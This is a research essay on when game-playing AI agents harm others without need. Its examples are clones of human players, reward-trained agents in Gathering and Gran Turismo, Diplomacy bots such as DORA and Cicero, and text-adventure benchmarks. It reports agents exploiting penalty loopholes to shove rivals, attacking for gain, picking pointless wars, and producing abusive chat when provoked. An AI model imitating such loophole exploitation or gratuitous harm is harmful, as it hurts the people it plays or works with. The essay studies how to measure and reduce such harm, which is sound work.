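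The judges were 65 crowdworkers who had passed a short test of *Minecraft* knowledge. They watched videos of two players side by side and said which had done better. In the village tasks, which made up 1,645 of the 3,049 comparisons, they also answered "Did the player harm the village?" for each player, with the same examples. This single question therefore covered harm to both buildings and villagers.

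Milani and colleagues report that no machine-learning agent did better than the two human experts on any of the judges' questions, including the one about harm to the village. The clones were therefore no gentler than the experts, who were two of the paper's authors and probably more careful than ordinary players. Milani and colleagues also expected an agent that pressed keys at random to do well on the question about harm and badly on all the others, presumably because it seldom manages to do anything. A clone could therefore do more damage than a random agent simply because it is more capable.

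The contractors' instructions make BASALT a rough test of how a clone behaves when trained on recordings with few harmful acts. If the contractors mostly left the village alone, any additional damage by a clone was probably a mistake, such as swinging an axe at the wrong moment. But the organisers did not check every recording, and they allowed contractors to kill surplus animals that wandered into a pen. The baseline clone also relied on visual features from an earlier model that had learned from about 70,000 hours of online *Minecraft* video.

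The judges' question does not separate harm with a purpose from harm without one. A player who has to put two animals in a new pen can save time by taking them from a neighbour's pen, so that harm is instrumental. Knocking a hole in the neighbour's house usually gains the player nothing. Milani and colleagues published the videos along with the answers, so other researchers could sort the harm into these types. They might find few cases for any one matchup, however, because only 394 comparisons were among the two best entries, the baseline clone, the random agent and the two humans. That is about 26 for each pair, spread over four tasks.

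### How the choice of recordings changes the clone

Researchers usually select recordings to improve a clone's skill, and this can change how much hostile play it learns from. Some recordings contain no hostile play because the game has no other players. This was true of the arcade game *Q\*bert*, for which Kanervisto and colleagues kept only the best 57 of 1,136 games.

Pearce and Zhu used a filter that bears more directly on taunting. They left out many of the six-second training stretches in which the player scored no kill. Teabagging follows a kill, so the filter raises the share of training moments in which people might do it. But it should not make the clone taunt after a larger share of its kills. If people taunt after 3% of kills in the full recordings, they will also do so after about 3% of the kills that remain. The rate could fall slightly, because when a kill comes near the end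 of one stretch, the taunt may come in the next, which is more likely to be left out if it contains no kill.

Highlight clips are riskier because someone chooses them after seeing what happened. If players taunted after 3% of their kills and were three times as likely to upload a kill that ended in a taunt, taunts would follow about 8.5% of the uploaded kills, and an accurate clone would learn that higher rate. But if editors cut each clip at the moment of the kill, most taunts would disappear. A dataset of highlights could make a clone either ruder or more polite than the players, and researchers would have to compare the clips with full matches to find out which.

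The largest recent models learn from far more video. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a model by behavioural cloning on 40,000 hours of online video from more than 1,000 games. They searched for videos that show a live picture of the player's controller on screen, and trained a separate network to read the button presses from it. The videos average an hour and 50 minutes, so they are mostly long recordings, which reduces the bias that highlight clips would introduce.

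Other choices could affect how much hostility the data contain. Magne and colleagues began with 71,000 hours of video and discarded segments in which the player did nothing more than half the time. This would remove players who sabotage a game by standing idle, but probably not those who crouch rapidly over a body. The videos come from only 818 creators, and controller displays first became popular among speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible. Creators may taunt more than other players to entertain an audience, or less because viewers know who they are.

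Being identifiable could make players considerably less aggressive. In the Tilburg experiment, students destroyed money far less often when their partner could tell who was to blame. Justesen and colleagues' recordings come from LAN parties, where people typically play in the same room, so those players may well be politer than strangers on a public server.

Magne and colleagues do not report how much of their video shows people playing against each other, or how much of it is hostile. More than half of the hours come from action role-playing games and platformers, which people often play alone. They tested the model on 30 tasks in ten games, including boss fights and navigation, and measured only whether it succeeded. They also mention Game-TARS, a 2025 model trained on 20,000 hours of data that combined play by paid contractors with examples of reasoning. Contractors who know they are being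 recorded have less reason to grief than anonymous players.

NitroGen's design limits the kinds of gratuitous aggression it can show. The model takes a single image as input and generates the next 16 steps of controller input together, which might be enough for it to crouch repeatedly over a visible body. But it has no memory of earlier events, so it cannot retaliate against a player for killing it a minute ago.

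### Preference tuning in Bleeding Edge

Developers could also try to remove hostile habits after cloning, as companies tune language models to be polite. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, tested this approach at Microsoft on *Bleeding Edge*, an online game for two teams of four. They cloned 9,875 hours of unfiltered play from 8,788 matches, and their agent could use all 12 buttons and both sticks of the controller. They write that such an agent will inevitably copy malicious players along with everyone else, though they did not measure whether theirs did. They compare this copying to the toxic replies of an untuned language model.

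The researchers tuned a harmless behaviour, the agent's choice of route at the start of a match. Each player begins by running for about ten seconds across a small island to one of three "jumppads", which launch the player towards the main part of the map. Human players use all three pads, but the researchers wanted an agent that always used a pad of their choosing.

The cloned agent reached a pad in 56% of 1,000 attempts, most often the middle one. Jelley and colleagues then trained it further on 300 successful human runs, 100 for each pad. After this training, it reached a pad 89% of the time and divided its runs more evenly among the three.

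Next, a program supplied the preferences by ranking recordings of the agent's own runs. It placed runs that reached the chosen pad first, those that reached another pad second and failures last, with faster runs ahead of slower ones. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two runs the program would rank higher. After about 100 comparisons, its predictions matched the program's rankings more than 90% of the time on new runs. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could make that many comparisons in under an hour. Finally, the agent practised for 9,600 attempts, about a day of game time, with the reward model scoring each run.

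When the chosen pad was the left one, the agent learned to reach it consistently. When it was the right one, the agent succeeded only about 40% of the time after the same amount of practice. The agent started half of its attempts on the right-hand side of the island, but only 1% of its successful runs to the right pad began there, so practice seldom produced a success to reward. The researchers fixed this by first training the agent on the 20% of its runs that the reward model scored highest. The agent then learned to reach the right pad within the same amount of training.

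This suggests that preference tuning could remove a taunt, but less easily if the taunt is rare. If the agent taunts in 1% of its runs, 1,000 recordings will contain about ten examples. The people ranking the recordings might not notice the taunts, and the reward model would have little to learn from. Taunting would also fade slowly during practice, as rare acts do in any training on reward. Further training on recordings without taunts might work faster.

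The result also depends on who does the ranking, since judges who find teabagging funny would make it more common. Jelley and colleagues ended each test when the agent reached a pad or ran out of time, so their results do not show whether tuning the first ten seconds changed how the agent treated opponents in the rest of the match.

### The missing measurement

To measure gratuitous aggression directly, researchers would need recordings of people playing against each other, a clone with the same controls as those people, and a definition of the act that a program can apply. For teabagging, the program could count each time a player crouches at least three times in four seconds beside an opponent they have just killed, with no other enemy in sight. The rate would be this count divided by the number of kills that gave the player such an opportunity. Players also crouch for tactical reasons,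 so the researchers should subtract the rate at which players make the same movement in similar places where there is no body.

Researchers could then compare the clone with people. In recorded moments left out of its training, the probability it assigns to taunting should be close to the rate at which people taunted. In live matches, it should taunt about as often as people do, unless small errors have led it into unfamiliar situations. A second clone, trained on the same recordings with every taunt deleted, would show how much of the behaviour comes from copying. An agent with the same controls, trained only on reward, would show how often the movement arises without human examples.

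The live test would need about 1,100 kills to estimate a taunt rate of 3% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. Pearce and Zhu's clone of public players scored 2.2 kills a minute against the built-in bots at medium difficulty, so a similar clone would need a little over eight hours. Their clone scored 0.68 kills a minute against human opponents, and at that rate the test would take about 27 hours.

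Measuring the human rate may take more work, because existing datasets contain errors. Magne and colleagues released their data, but their network read each button correctly in only about 96% of frames. If people taunt in one frame out of a thousand, wrong readings would far outnumber real taunts. Requiring several presses in a row beside a body would remove most false cases, and someone could check the rest by watching the video.

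The same method would work for other kinds of harm, such as shooting at teammates or blocking doorways, but researchers would also have to change the situation to separate hostility from clumsiness. For example, they could replace the teammate in a doorway with a crate of the same size. A clone that has only learned to stop in doorways would stand there equally often in either case, while one that has copied griefers should block the doorway more often when a teammate is trying to get through.

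## Aggression in agents trained on reward alone

Agents that have never seen a person play still attack each other, push rivals off racetracks and drag out games they have already won. In most documented cases, the harm brings the agent some reward or comes from poor control. Chess and Go engines are the clearest exceptions, since they can waste an opponent's time without gaining anything.

### Attacks in a game about apples

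*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes Gathering, a small game built at the AI company DeepMind to see when agents learn to fight. Two agents move around a grid and collect apples, which are worth one point each and grow back after a fixed delay. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent can move, turn, stand still, or fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits take the other agent out of the game for a set time. Neither agent gains or loses points from a hit, so the only possible benefit of attacking is having the apples to oneself for a while.

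Each agent learned separately, using a network that estimated the future reward from each of the eight actions. It acted entirely at random at first, then increasingly chose the action with the highest estimate, until only 10% of its actions were random. The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a beaten agent stayed out of the game. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired most often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time.

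Suppose an attack takes ten steps of chasing and aiming and removes the rival for 25 steps. If apples are scarce, each agent might collect 0.2 apples a step while sharing and 0.4 while alone, so the attacker gives up two apples and gains five. If apples grow back faster than the agents can collect them, each agent gets 0.4 a step with or without a rival, so the attacker gives up four apples and gains none.

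Other results suggest that the agents attacked to get apples. The benefit of an attack comes later, and agents that gave more weight to later rewards attacked more. When apples were extremely plentiful, even these agents did not learn to attack.

It is harder to tell whether the firing ever stopped completely. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), written for general readers, says that agents with enough apples learn to "peacefully coexist". The original paper describes these agents only as "less aggressive", and its measure counts every shot, even those that hit nobody. An agent that picks one of eight actions at random 10% of the time will fire by accident in 1.25% of its steps, or about 12 times in a full game. If the researchers counted shots with this random exploration still running, the rate could not have reached zero even if the agents had learned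 to be completely peaceful.

Agents with larger networks fired more, however scarce apples were. Leibo and colleagues point out that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking up apples, so the extra firing need not reflect a preference for fighting. An agent that aims better also spends less time on each attack, so attacking is worthwhile even when there is less to gain.

### How tagging spread from scarcity to plenty

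*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studies a similar game with more agents, in which apples grow back faster if other apples remain nearby. If the agents take every apple in a patch, none grow back there until the game resets. One hit from the beam removes an agent from the game for 25 steps, and again the hit doesn't directly change anyone's score.

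For roughly the first 900 games, apples were plentiful and tagging declined. Perolat and colleagues explain that the agents found no benefit in tagging and quickly learned not to do it. This is close to a direct test of whether pointless attacks fade under reward training. But the agents started out acting at random and gradually did so less, so some of the decline would have happened even if they had learned nothing about tagging.

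The agents then became so good at collecting apples that they stripped the map about halfway through each game. From around the 1,500th game, they began tagging each other over the last apples, and as training continued they did so even when apples were more and more plentiful. An observer who saw only the later games might well call this gratuitous, since agents attacked their neighbours even with apples all around them.

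However, the attacks probably still increased the attackers' reward. With fewer agents harvesting, the apples lasted the whole game, whereas agents without a beam often ran out of apples. After 3,000 games, an agent that tagged collected more than one that did not, regardless of how many others tagged. In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents had a working beam. It drove the others out of one part of the map, harvested that area sustainably and collected more apples than they did.

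These comparisons are between whole strategies, so they do not show that every tag was useful. An agent could have learned to tag when apples were scarce and then kept tagging where it gained nothing. To check, researchers could replay the same moment many times with and without the tag and compare how many apples the tagger then collects.

Later work still uses these games. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes the same three stages and says the apples recover because agents exclude competitors, without any voluntary restraint. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which tests game strategies written by language models, notes that aggression in Gathering wastes time and lowers the total reward. An attack can lower the group's total reward and still be instrumental, because it only has to benefit the attacker.

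### Harm that the agent ignores

Some agents harm others without gaining anything from the harm itself. In the game Coins, each of two agents has its own colour of coin. An agent earns points for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses points. The agent takes the coin for the points it earns, and would take it just as readily if the other agent lost nothing.

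Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, trained agents on Coins and eight other games. When each agent was rewarded only for its own points, the average return in Coins was 39. When the other agent's points also counted, at half the weight of its own, the average rose to 162, close to the 164 that agents reached when they shared all their points. So the agents largely stopped taking coins that made the other lose points once that loss counted in their own reward.

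A similar kind of harm occurred in a version of the apple game. Agents trained on their own reward would often take the last apple in a patch, which permanently destroyed the patch for everyone. One such agent was enough to severely reduce the others' returns. Agents trained this way averaged 67, compared with 420 for agents that shared all their points. Taking the last apple also hurts the taker later, but an agent trying to maximize only its own total may still do it because it bears only part of the future loss and another agent may take the apple if it doesn't.

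### Paying to hurt someone

A better test for spite is an action that harms others and lowers the agent's own reward. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, a 2020 paper on how agents learn to enforce rules, included such an action. Agents foraged for berries, and the game marked those that ate forbidden ones so that others could punish them. An agent that punished an unmarked one lost 20 points, and its victim lost 35. Agents did this early in training, but they later learned to punish accurately and did not go back to punishing indiscriminately. The early attacks on unmarked agents therefore look like mistakes made while learning.

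A mushroom game in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for groups of agents, is even closer to a test of spite. Red mushrooms give the eater one point, while green and blue ones also benefit others. An agent that eats an orange mushroom loses 0.1 points and destroys each red mushroom on the map with a probability of 25%.

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained five agents together on this game, each with a different attitude to the others built into its reward. An agent with attitude angle θ learned from

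own reward × cos θ + average reward of the others × sin θ

An agent with an angle of 0° is purely selfish, and one with an angle of 90° cares only about the others. One agent had an angle of −15°, which makes other agents' losses worth about 0.27 times as much to it as its own gains. It should eat an orange mushroom if doing so makes the others lose more than about 0.37 points each on average, or 1.5 points in total across the four of them. On a map with six red mushrooms, eating an orange one destroys 1.5 reds on average, so the agent would about break even if the others would otherwise have eaten those reds. This estimate ignores the 15 steps the eater spends unable to move and any red mushrooms it would have eaten itself.

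Madhushani and colleagues found that agents with a "low (or negative)" angle ate red mushrooms and even orange ones. The −15° agent was spiteful in the plainest sense, because it learned to value harming others. But the researchers gave it that value, so the result does not show that reward training produces spite by itself.

Their wording seems to include the 0° agent too, which would be more surprising, since it had no direct reason to give up reward to make others lose theirs. Eating orange mushrooms might have helped it indirectly by leaving the others with more of the kinds that benefit everyone, or it might simply have learned badly. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained agents on the same game using only their own rewards. These agents ate almost exclusively red mushrooms, although green ones would have earned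 them more in the long run. This was a selfish mistake, and the agents seldom gave up reward to hurt anyone.

Designers can also build in different attitudes to different agents. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes rewarding agents for the survival of others that share their "genes". It predicts that unrelated agents will be indifferent to each other when food is plentiful but will probably learn to attack when it is scarce. The same pattern appears in Gathering, and it does not require agents to dislike strangers.

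### Teaching a racing agent manners

Gran Turismo Sophy is a racing agent that learned by trial and error, without recordings of human driving. Its developers wanted it to beat the best players of *Gran Turismo Sport*, a realistic racing game in which human referees, called stewards, penalise dangerous driving at professional events. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes the agent's aggression in unusual detail.

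The first penalty applied to any collision, whoever caused it, and made the agent too timid. It braked when other cars came near and gave way when it didn't need to. A very large penalty made the agent pull over to the side of the road, wait for everyone to pass, and then drive round alone.

The developers then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules based on conversations with stewards. Every version had loopholes that let the agent hit other cars without a penalty. In an internal test just over a week before its first event against top players, in July 2021, the agent pushed cars out of its way and blocked aggressively. The testers warned that stewards would disqualify it from the event.

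In the remaining week, the developers combined three penalties:

| Penalty | When it applied |
|---|---|
| Any collision | A small penalty for all contact, whoever was to blame |
| Rear end | When the agent hit a car from behind, in proportion to the square of the difference in speed |
| Unsporting collision | For contact that was probably the agent's fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight (used on one track only) |

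Because the speed difference is squared, hitting a car while going 20 km/h faster incurs four times the penalty for hitting it while going 10 km/h faster. The small general penalty closed the loopholes by penalizing all contact. The rules could still miss some kinds of bad driving. An agent that braked on an empty straight so that the car behind ran into it would probably receive only the small general penalty, because the other two penalties mainly targeted the car that hit the other.

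The human team won in July. *Sony’s racing AI destroyed its human competitors by being nice (and fast)*, an article in MIT Technology Review, describes Sophy as too aggressive at some moments and too timid at others, and cites its penalties as a key reason for the loss. Takuma Miyazono, one of the human drivers, recalled Sophy taking corners so aggressively that it pushed people off the track. Sony AI's own figures seem milder, with two collision infractions and a warning for its agents, against one infraction for the humans. These numbers are too small to show that Sophy drove worse than people, but Miyazono also said that the human drivers held back in corners to avoid being run off the road, which may have prevented further collisions.

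The developers improved the agent again and held a rematch in October. Sophy won individually and as a team, according to Scientific American's *AI Outraces Human Champs at the Video Game Gran Turismo* (2022). Miyazono now found that Sophy left just enough space for another car when they entered a corner side by side.

Most of Sophy's early aggression was instrumental, since shoving a car aside or blocking it can gain or protect a place. After the developers added a penalty for all contact and retrained the agent, its behavior changed as one would expect if it was not spiteful. But the penalty may not explain all of the change, because the developers also selected the best-behaved agents from each new batch and, before October, gave Sophy a larger network and better training opponents.

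Some collisions were probably accidents, because one early version detected other cars with virtual rays and could miss a car that fell between two of them. The choice of training opponents also affected how agents drove. In a later experiment, Sony AI trained five agents against only the game's built-in drivers, and the agents caused many collisions when they raced the October version of Sophy. The built-in drivers behaved too much alike for the agents to learn how to handle anyone else. Sony AI trained another five against agents that often caused accidents. These five became timid, apparently because they had learned that being near another car usually meant a crash. This suggests that agents don't simply pick up aggression from their opponents.

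Agents can also develop a stable pattern of bullying without hostility. *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025) trained two agents to reach their targets without colliding. One learned to always drive straight at its target, and the other learned to get out of the way, which left it slightly worse off. The first agent is taking the quickest route past a partner that reliably yields, though it may look like a bully.

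Sophy learned without human examples, but people still set its standards of conduct. They decided what counted as a foul, tested the agent against top drivers every week or two before the rematch, and chose which versions to keep. Developers who avoid player data, as Forza's eventually did, therefore still have to define good conduct and decide how heavily to penalize violations.

### Engines that seem to toy with people

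A chess or Go engine can seem to mock its opponent through its moves alone, by taking longer to win than it needs to. Engines that learn by self-play usually receive a single reward at the end of the game, based on whether they won, drew or lost. A win in 20 moves earns the same reward as a win in 80, so training does little to discourage slow wins.

When a chess engine is far ahead and ten moves all win with near certainty, tiny errors in its estimates decide which one it plays. It may shuffle its king back and forth, pass up a checkmate in two moves, or promote a pawn to a bishop when a queen would finish the game sooner. A human who played this way would probably mean it as an insult, and a person playing against the engine may well take it as one.

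In Go, where the player with more points wins, the same kind of training can make an engine give points away. It will choose a move with a 99% chance of winning by half a point over one with a 98% chance of winning by 20 points. The choice is cautious, though an opponent may mistake it for careless play out of contempt. It is also instrumental, because it slightly improves the chance of winning, whereas the chess engine's dawdling doesn't improve anything.

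Discounting later rewards, a common practice in training, would give an engine some incentive to win quickly. The Gathering agents, for example, discounted rewards by 1% per step, so a reward 50 steps away was worth only about 60% as much as an immediate one. Engines trained on the final result alone typically have no such discount. Chess lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so an engine must eventually make progress to win, but it may not do so until the limit is close.

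The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned chess by playing against itself, used a more direct remedy. They trained its network to predict how many moves remain in the game, as well as who will win. When the engine is winning, its search adds a small bonus to moves that should end the game sooner. The bonus is capped, so it mainly decides between moves that are about equally good and is unlikely to make the engine risk the win to finish faster.

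This remedy is also similar to the small-penalty test for spite, but it uses a bonus instead of a penalty. An engine with no preference about the length of the game should choose the faster win if there is even a small bonus for it. The engine picks its moves by searching with the current scoring, so changing the scoring can affect its play immediately, without retraining the part of the network that estimates who will win.

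When Leela is losing, the bonus instead favours moves that prolong the game. A human opponent with a won position may then have to play on against a long, hopeless defence, and could easily mistake it for stubbornness.

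## Direct comparisons in Diplomacy and text adventures

Agents trained on human play and agents trained without it have rarely played the same games. The main exceptions are the board game Diplomacy and two collections of text adventures. In Diplomacy, an agent that had never seen human play picked more pointless fights than agents trained to stay close to human play. In one of the text-adventure collections, an agent trained for reward did only slightly more harm than one that chose at random, and most of that harm earned no points.

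### Why needless attacks are costly in Diplomacy

Diplomacy's seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and a player wins outright by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them together. A unit can move, stay put or support another unit, even a rival's, and the side with more support takes the space. If support is equal, usually nobody moves. A player can therefore rarely advance alone, and one who attacks three neighbours at once will probably lose ground to all of them.

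Most attacks in Diplomacy are instrumental, but some benefit only a third player. Suppose France attacks Italy, its only ally, and both end up weaker. The attack is gratuitous because it harmed Italy without helping France, even if France thought it was good strategy.

Much of the AI research on Diplomacy uses a version called no-press, in which players cannot talk. They can signal only through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit.

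### An agent that never saw a human game

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, starting from networks with random settings. On each turn of a training game, the program sampled promising orders for every player and searched for a combination in which no player could do better by changing only their own orders. The networks then learned to predict which orders this search would choose and how well each player would score.

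DORA beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, where there are no allies to offend. It took 87% of the points over 26 games, or 78% after an adjustment for luck.

DORA did much worse with seven players, where an average player scores 14.3%. A single DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games, scored 11.0%. A single SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. When the researchers trained a second DORA separately, one agent from either run scored only 3% to 8% among six from the other, so SearchBot's low score doesn't necessarily reflect hostility towards agents that play like people. They concluded that each run develops its own conventions, such as which unit attacks and which one supports it. An outsider's orders don't fit these conventions, so the other six cooperate with each other and the outsider loses.

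### DORA and Diplodocus against people

Bakhtin and colleagues later entered DORA and three other agents in a no-press tournament with 62 human players. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was an AI but not which. Two of the other agents were versions of Diplodocus, which learned by human-regularised training. The fourth agent, BRBot, trained for reward alone, but against six models of human players, not copies of itself.

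| Agent | Training | Average score against people |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Reward only, against itself | 13% |
| BRBot | Reward only, against clones of people | 23% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Reward, with a weaker pull towards human play | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Reward, with a stronger pull towards human play | 27% |

Each score has a standard error of three or four percentage points, so the top three agents are too close to rank, but DORA's lower score is probably not due to chance.

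Three expert players also each reviewed seven games per agent, without knowing which agent was which. One wrote that DORA "routinely picked fights in theaters it had no business being in". Another found that it attacked too many players at once, without considering that this would turn them against it. The third singled out a game in which DORA, playing France, attacked Italy, its only ally.

These attacks are gratuitous by the definition used here, because they hurt other players and left DORA worse off. They were probably miscalculations, since DORA had played only against copies of itself and had learned how those copies responded to attacks, but people responded differently. Still, the agent without human data did more pointless harm than the agents with it, the opposite of what one would expect if imitation were the main source of such harm.

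Three experts gave the Diplodocus agents mixed reviews. One praised Diplodocus-High for letting weak allies survive when it could easily have taken their centres, but added that in other games it picked fights with everyone and defeated itself. Another said it was the agent they would least like to work with, because it seemed to be "very much in it for itself". One expert found Diplodocus-Low too aggressive for tournament play, another thought it very weak, and the third thought it very strong. Even so, all three chose a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

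BRBot's play suggests that human data may help mainly by providing realistic opponents. BRBot had no incentive to play like a person, but it had learned how people respond. The experts complained about its clumsy offers of help, and one noted that it would still betray a partner when it saw a chance, but none described needless wars like those they saw in DORA's games. An agent trained against opponents that retaliate as people do should learn that pointless attacks leave it worse off.

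The experts judged strength and cooperation, but nobody counted needless attacks. None of the four agents was trained only to imitate people, so the tournament compares training on reward alone with training on reward plus human data. It cannot show how often an agent that only copies people would attack for no gain.

### Grudges, real and copied

One expert, judging mainly from one game, thought that DORA failed to allow for "vindictiveness". DORA was playing Turkey and repeatedly seemed to play as if Russia would not attack, apparently because attacking was not Russia's best move. If this reading is right, self-play had trained DORA not to allow for grudges, presumably because the copies it played against never acted vindictively.

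Cicero, an agent that plays the full game with private chat, provides better evidence about copied social habits. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how it combines a language model that writes the messages with a planner that predicts the other players' orders from the board and the chat. In 40 online games, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. The researchers had not told these opponents that they were facing an AI.

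The team also built plain clones that copied both the moves and the messages of human players. In the paper's supplement, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) report simulated games in which one agent played against six of these clones. If that agent is also a clone, it scores 14.3% by symmetry. Its score fell to 1.1% when the researchers silenced it and rose to 23.6% when they had it send about four times as many messages.

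The content of the messages seemed to matter little. Cicero did slightly better against the clones when its nonsense filters were turned off, because it then sent more messages. Brown and colleagues explain that people who exchange many friendly messages usually treat each other well, and that the clones had learned this association without the reasons behind it. When Cicero played against six other Ciceros, sending more messages raised its score only from 14.3% to 15.7%.

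The clones favoured talkative players and may have turned on silent ones, though a silent player also loses the chance to coordinate. They seem to have copied a rule from people without the judgement that normally goes with it. One clone, playing England, was 94% likely to ship an army to Norway. Then Russia thanked it for agreeing to go to Belgium, although it had agreed to nothing, and the clone became 85% likely to go there. A clone this suggestible could probably also copy a grudge from the tone of a conversation, but the researchers did not test that.

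Cicero responds to hostility by updating its predictions. In one example, Cicero was playing France and offered England a truce. If England accepted, Cicero expected England to withdraw and pulled back its own fleet. If England replied that it could not trust Cicero after they had fought all game, Cicero put the chance of an English attack at about 90%, kept its armies on the coast and used the fleet to attack Edinburgh. This was a reasonable precaution against an expected attack, though it looks like retaliation for a snub.

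Imitating human play could still make Cicero somewhat spiteful. When choosing its own orders, Cicero rates each option by its expected score plus 0.003 times the natural logarithm of the probability that a person would choose it. Suppose people in its position are ten times as likely to take revenge on a traitor as to make the most profitable move. Cicero will then take revenge if doing so lowers its expected score by less than 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.7 percentage points. Imitated spite could therefore decide between options of nearly equal value, but could not make Cicero sacrifice much of its expected score.

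### Abuse in Cicero's chat

Cicero's language model learned from 12.9 million messages that people sent in 40,408 games on the site webDiplomacy. Brown and colleagues found many offensive, hateful and aggressive messages among them. They set aside about 20,000 messages for validation and trained the model on all the rest, including the abusive ones. For a separate model that predicted players' orders from the chat, they removed the 5% of turns in which players seemed most likely to be lying.

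The researchers dealt with abuse by filtering the messages Cicero sent. Standard toxicity detectors were no use because "Let's attack France" is a polite message in Diplomacy. The researchers started with a public list of offensive words and added hostile phrases from the human chat, including some that were merely rude. They then gave the model an aggressive message followed by an opening such as "He's such a..." and added the insults it produced to the list.

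The filter caught four (0.3%) of 1,330 unfiltered messages sampled from Cicero's league games. At that rate, about 16 of the 5,277 messages Cicero sent in the league would have been offensive or rude. A word list misses insults that use ordinary words, so the true number could be higher.

This low rate doesn't show that the model was politer than the people it learned from, which would require running the same filter over the human messages. The team also probably reduced the abuse by having the model write in the style of the top fifth of players and showing it friendly messages by experts before it wrote its first message of a game. They also had it draw each word only from the most likely candidates, which together made up 90% of the probability, so it would seldom have used an insult that was rare in that context.

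Brown and colleagues found that the model rarely produced offensive messages in a peaceful conversation, but that hostile prompts easily provoked them. This is to be expected from a model that has copied how people answer abuse. Such replies are mostly gratuitous, since insulting a neighbour seldom wins support for an attack, though a threat sometimes might.

### Jiminy Cricket

Text adventures describe a scene in words, and the player types commands such as "open door" or "take lamp". For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues went through the source code of 25 such games from the 1980s and labelled every action that was morally good or bad. They scored harm to others as 1 for lying, trespassing and rudeness, 2 for theft and injury, and 3 for killing and torture. An agent's harm score is the total over one attempt at a game, averaged over all 25 games and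 several starting points in each.

Their main agent combined imitation with reward. A language model proposed commands for each scene, and a second network, trained by trial and error, estimated how many points each command would lead to. The agent then picked a command at random, favouring those with higher estimates. The language model, introduced in *Keep CALM and Explore* (2020), had learned from 426 transcripts of a group that meets regularly to play text adventures. Its developers removed the players' chat with each other, so the model learned only the commands that people gave to the game. Hendrycks and colleagues retrained it without the 25 test games.

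They also tested an agent that chose at random from the same proposals, another called NAIL that followed hand-written rules, and walkthroughs by human experts.

| Agent | Harm to others | Share of available points earned |
|---|---|---|
| NAIL, hand-written rules | 2.59 | 0.9% |
| Random choice among the proposals | 2.75 | 0.9% |
| Reward-trained choice among the proposals | 3.13 | 3.7% |
| Reward-trained, with a moral filter | 1.90 | 3.6% |
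| Reward-trained, with a filter that used the true labels | 0.13 | 3.5% |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

The random agent did 88% as much harm as the reward-trained one, so reward training can't account for most of the harm. The difference between them depends heavily on one game, *Starcross*, without which the averages are about 2.7 and 2.8. The reward-trained agent did more harm than the random one in 15 games and less in nine, which could easily be chance.

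The trained agent did gratuitous harm in *Starcross*. It scored 10.76 for harm, against 4.34 for the random agent, and finished with slightly fewer points than it started with. It may have kept repeating harmful actions simply because nothing it tried earned any reward.

The random agent chose from commands proposed by a human-trained model, so its score doesn't show how much harm arises without human examples. NAIL is a better guide. Its total is only slightly lower, but the researchers ran it for 300 steps and limited the other agents to 100, so it may have done only about a third as much harm per command. This gives some support to the idea that learning from human examples makes agents more harmful, though NAIL may have typed many commands that had no effect.

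### What the moral filter shows

The filter was another language model, trained to judge short descriptions of everyday behaviour. It received each proposed command as a sentence beginning with "I", such as "I steal the lamp". If it judged the command wrong, the program subtracted 10 from the command's estimated value, which in practice ruled it out. Average harm fell by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90. (The paper's text gives a reduction of 64%, which doesn't match its averages.) The agent earned almost as many points as it did without the filter.

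This works like the payoff test in reverse, since the researchers removed the harm and checked whether the reward fell. Filtering with the true labels removed 96% of the harm, while the share of points earned fell only from 3.7% to 3.5%, so nearly all of the harm was unnecessary for the agent's score. The agent also earned most of its points early in each attempt but kept doing harm at a steady rate, which suggests that the points did not come from the harm.

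Hendrycks and colleagues also tried something close to the small-penalty test for spite. They retrained the agent with a penalty of half a point for every act labelled as harmful, and its harm score fell by 60%, to 1.26. The remaining harm need not be spite, because the agent's rule for choosing commands makes a lower-valued command less likely but doesn't rule it out. Lowering a command's value by 0.5 multiplies its odds against the alternatives by exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. Lowering it by 10, as the filter did, multiplies them by less than 0.0001.

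More of the harm is instrumental when a player finishes the games. The researchers labeled 17.2% of the point-earning actions in the expert walkthroughs as immoral. The experts did far more total harm than the reward-trained agent because they completed every game, but they did only about a sixth as much per point earned. A stronger agent might therefore do more harm overall, with a smaller share of it being pointless.

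### MACHIAVELLI

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan et al., 2023) uses stories in which the player chooses from a list of options instead of typing commands. It counts ethical violations and measures how much power the player gains and how much the player's choices harm others' wellbeing. Pan and colleagues compared agents trained for reward, agents that used language models and an agent that picked options at random.

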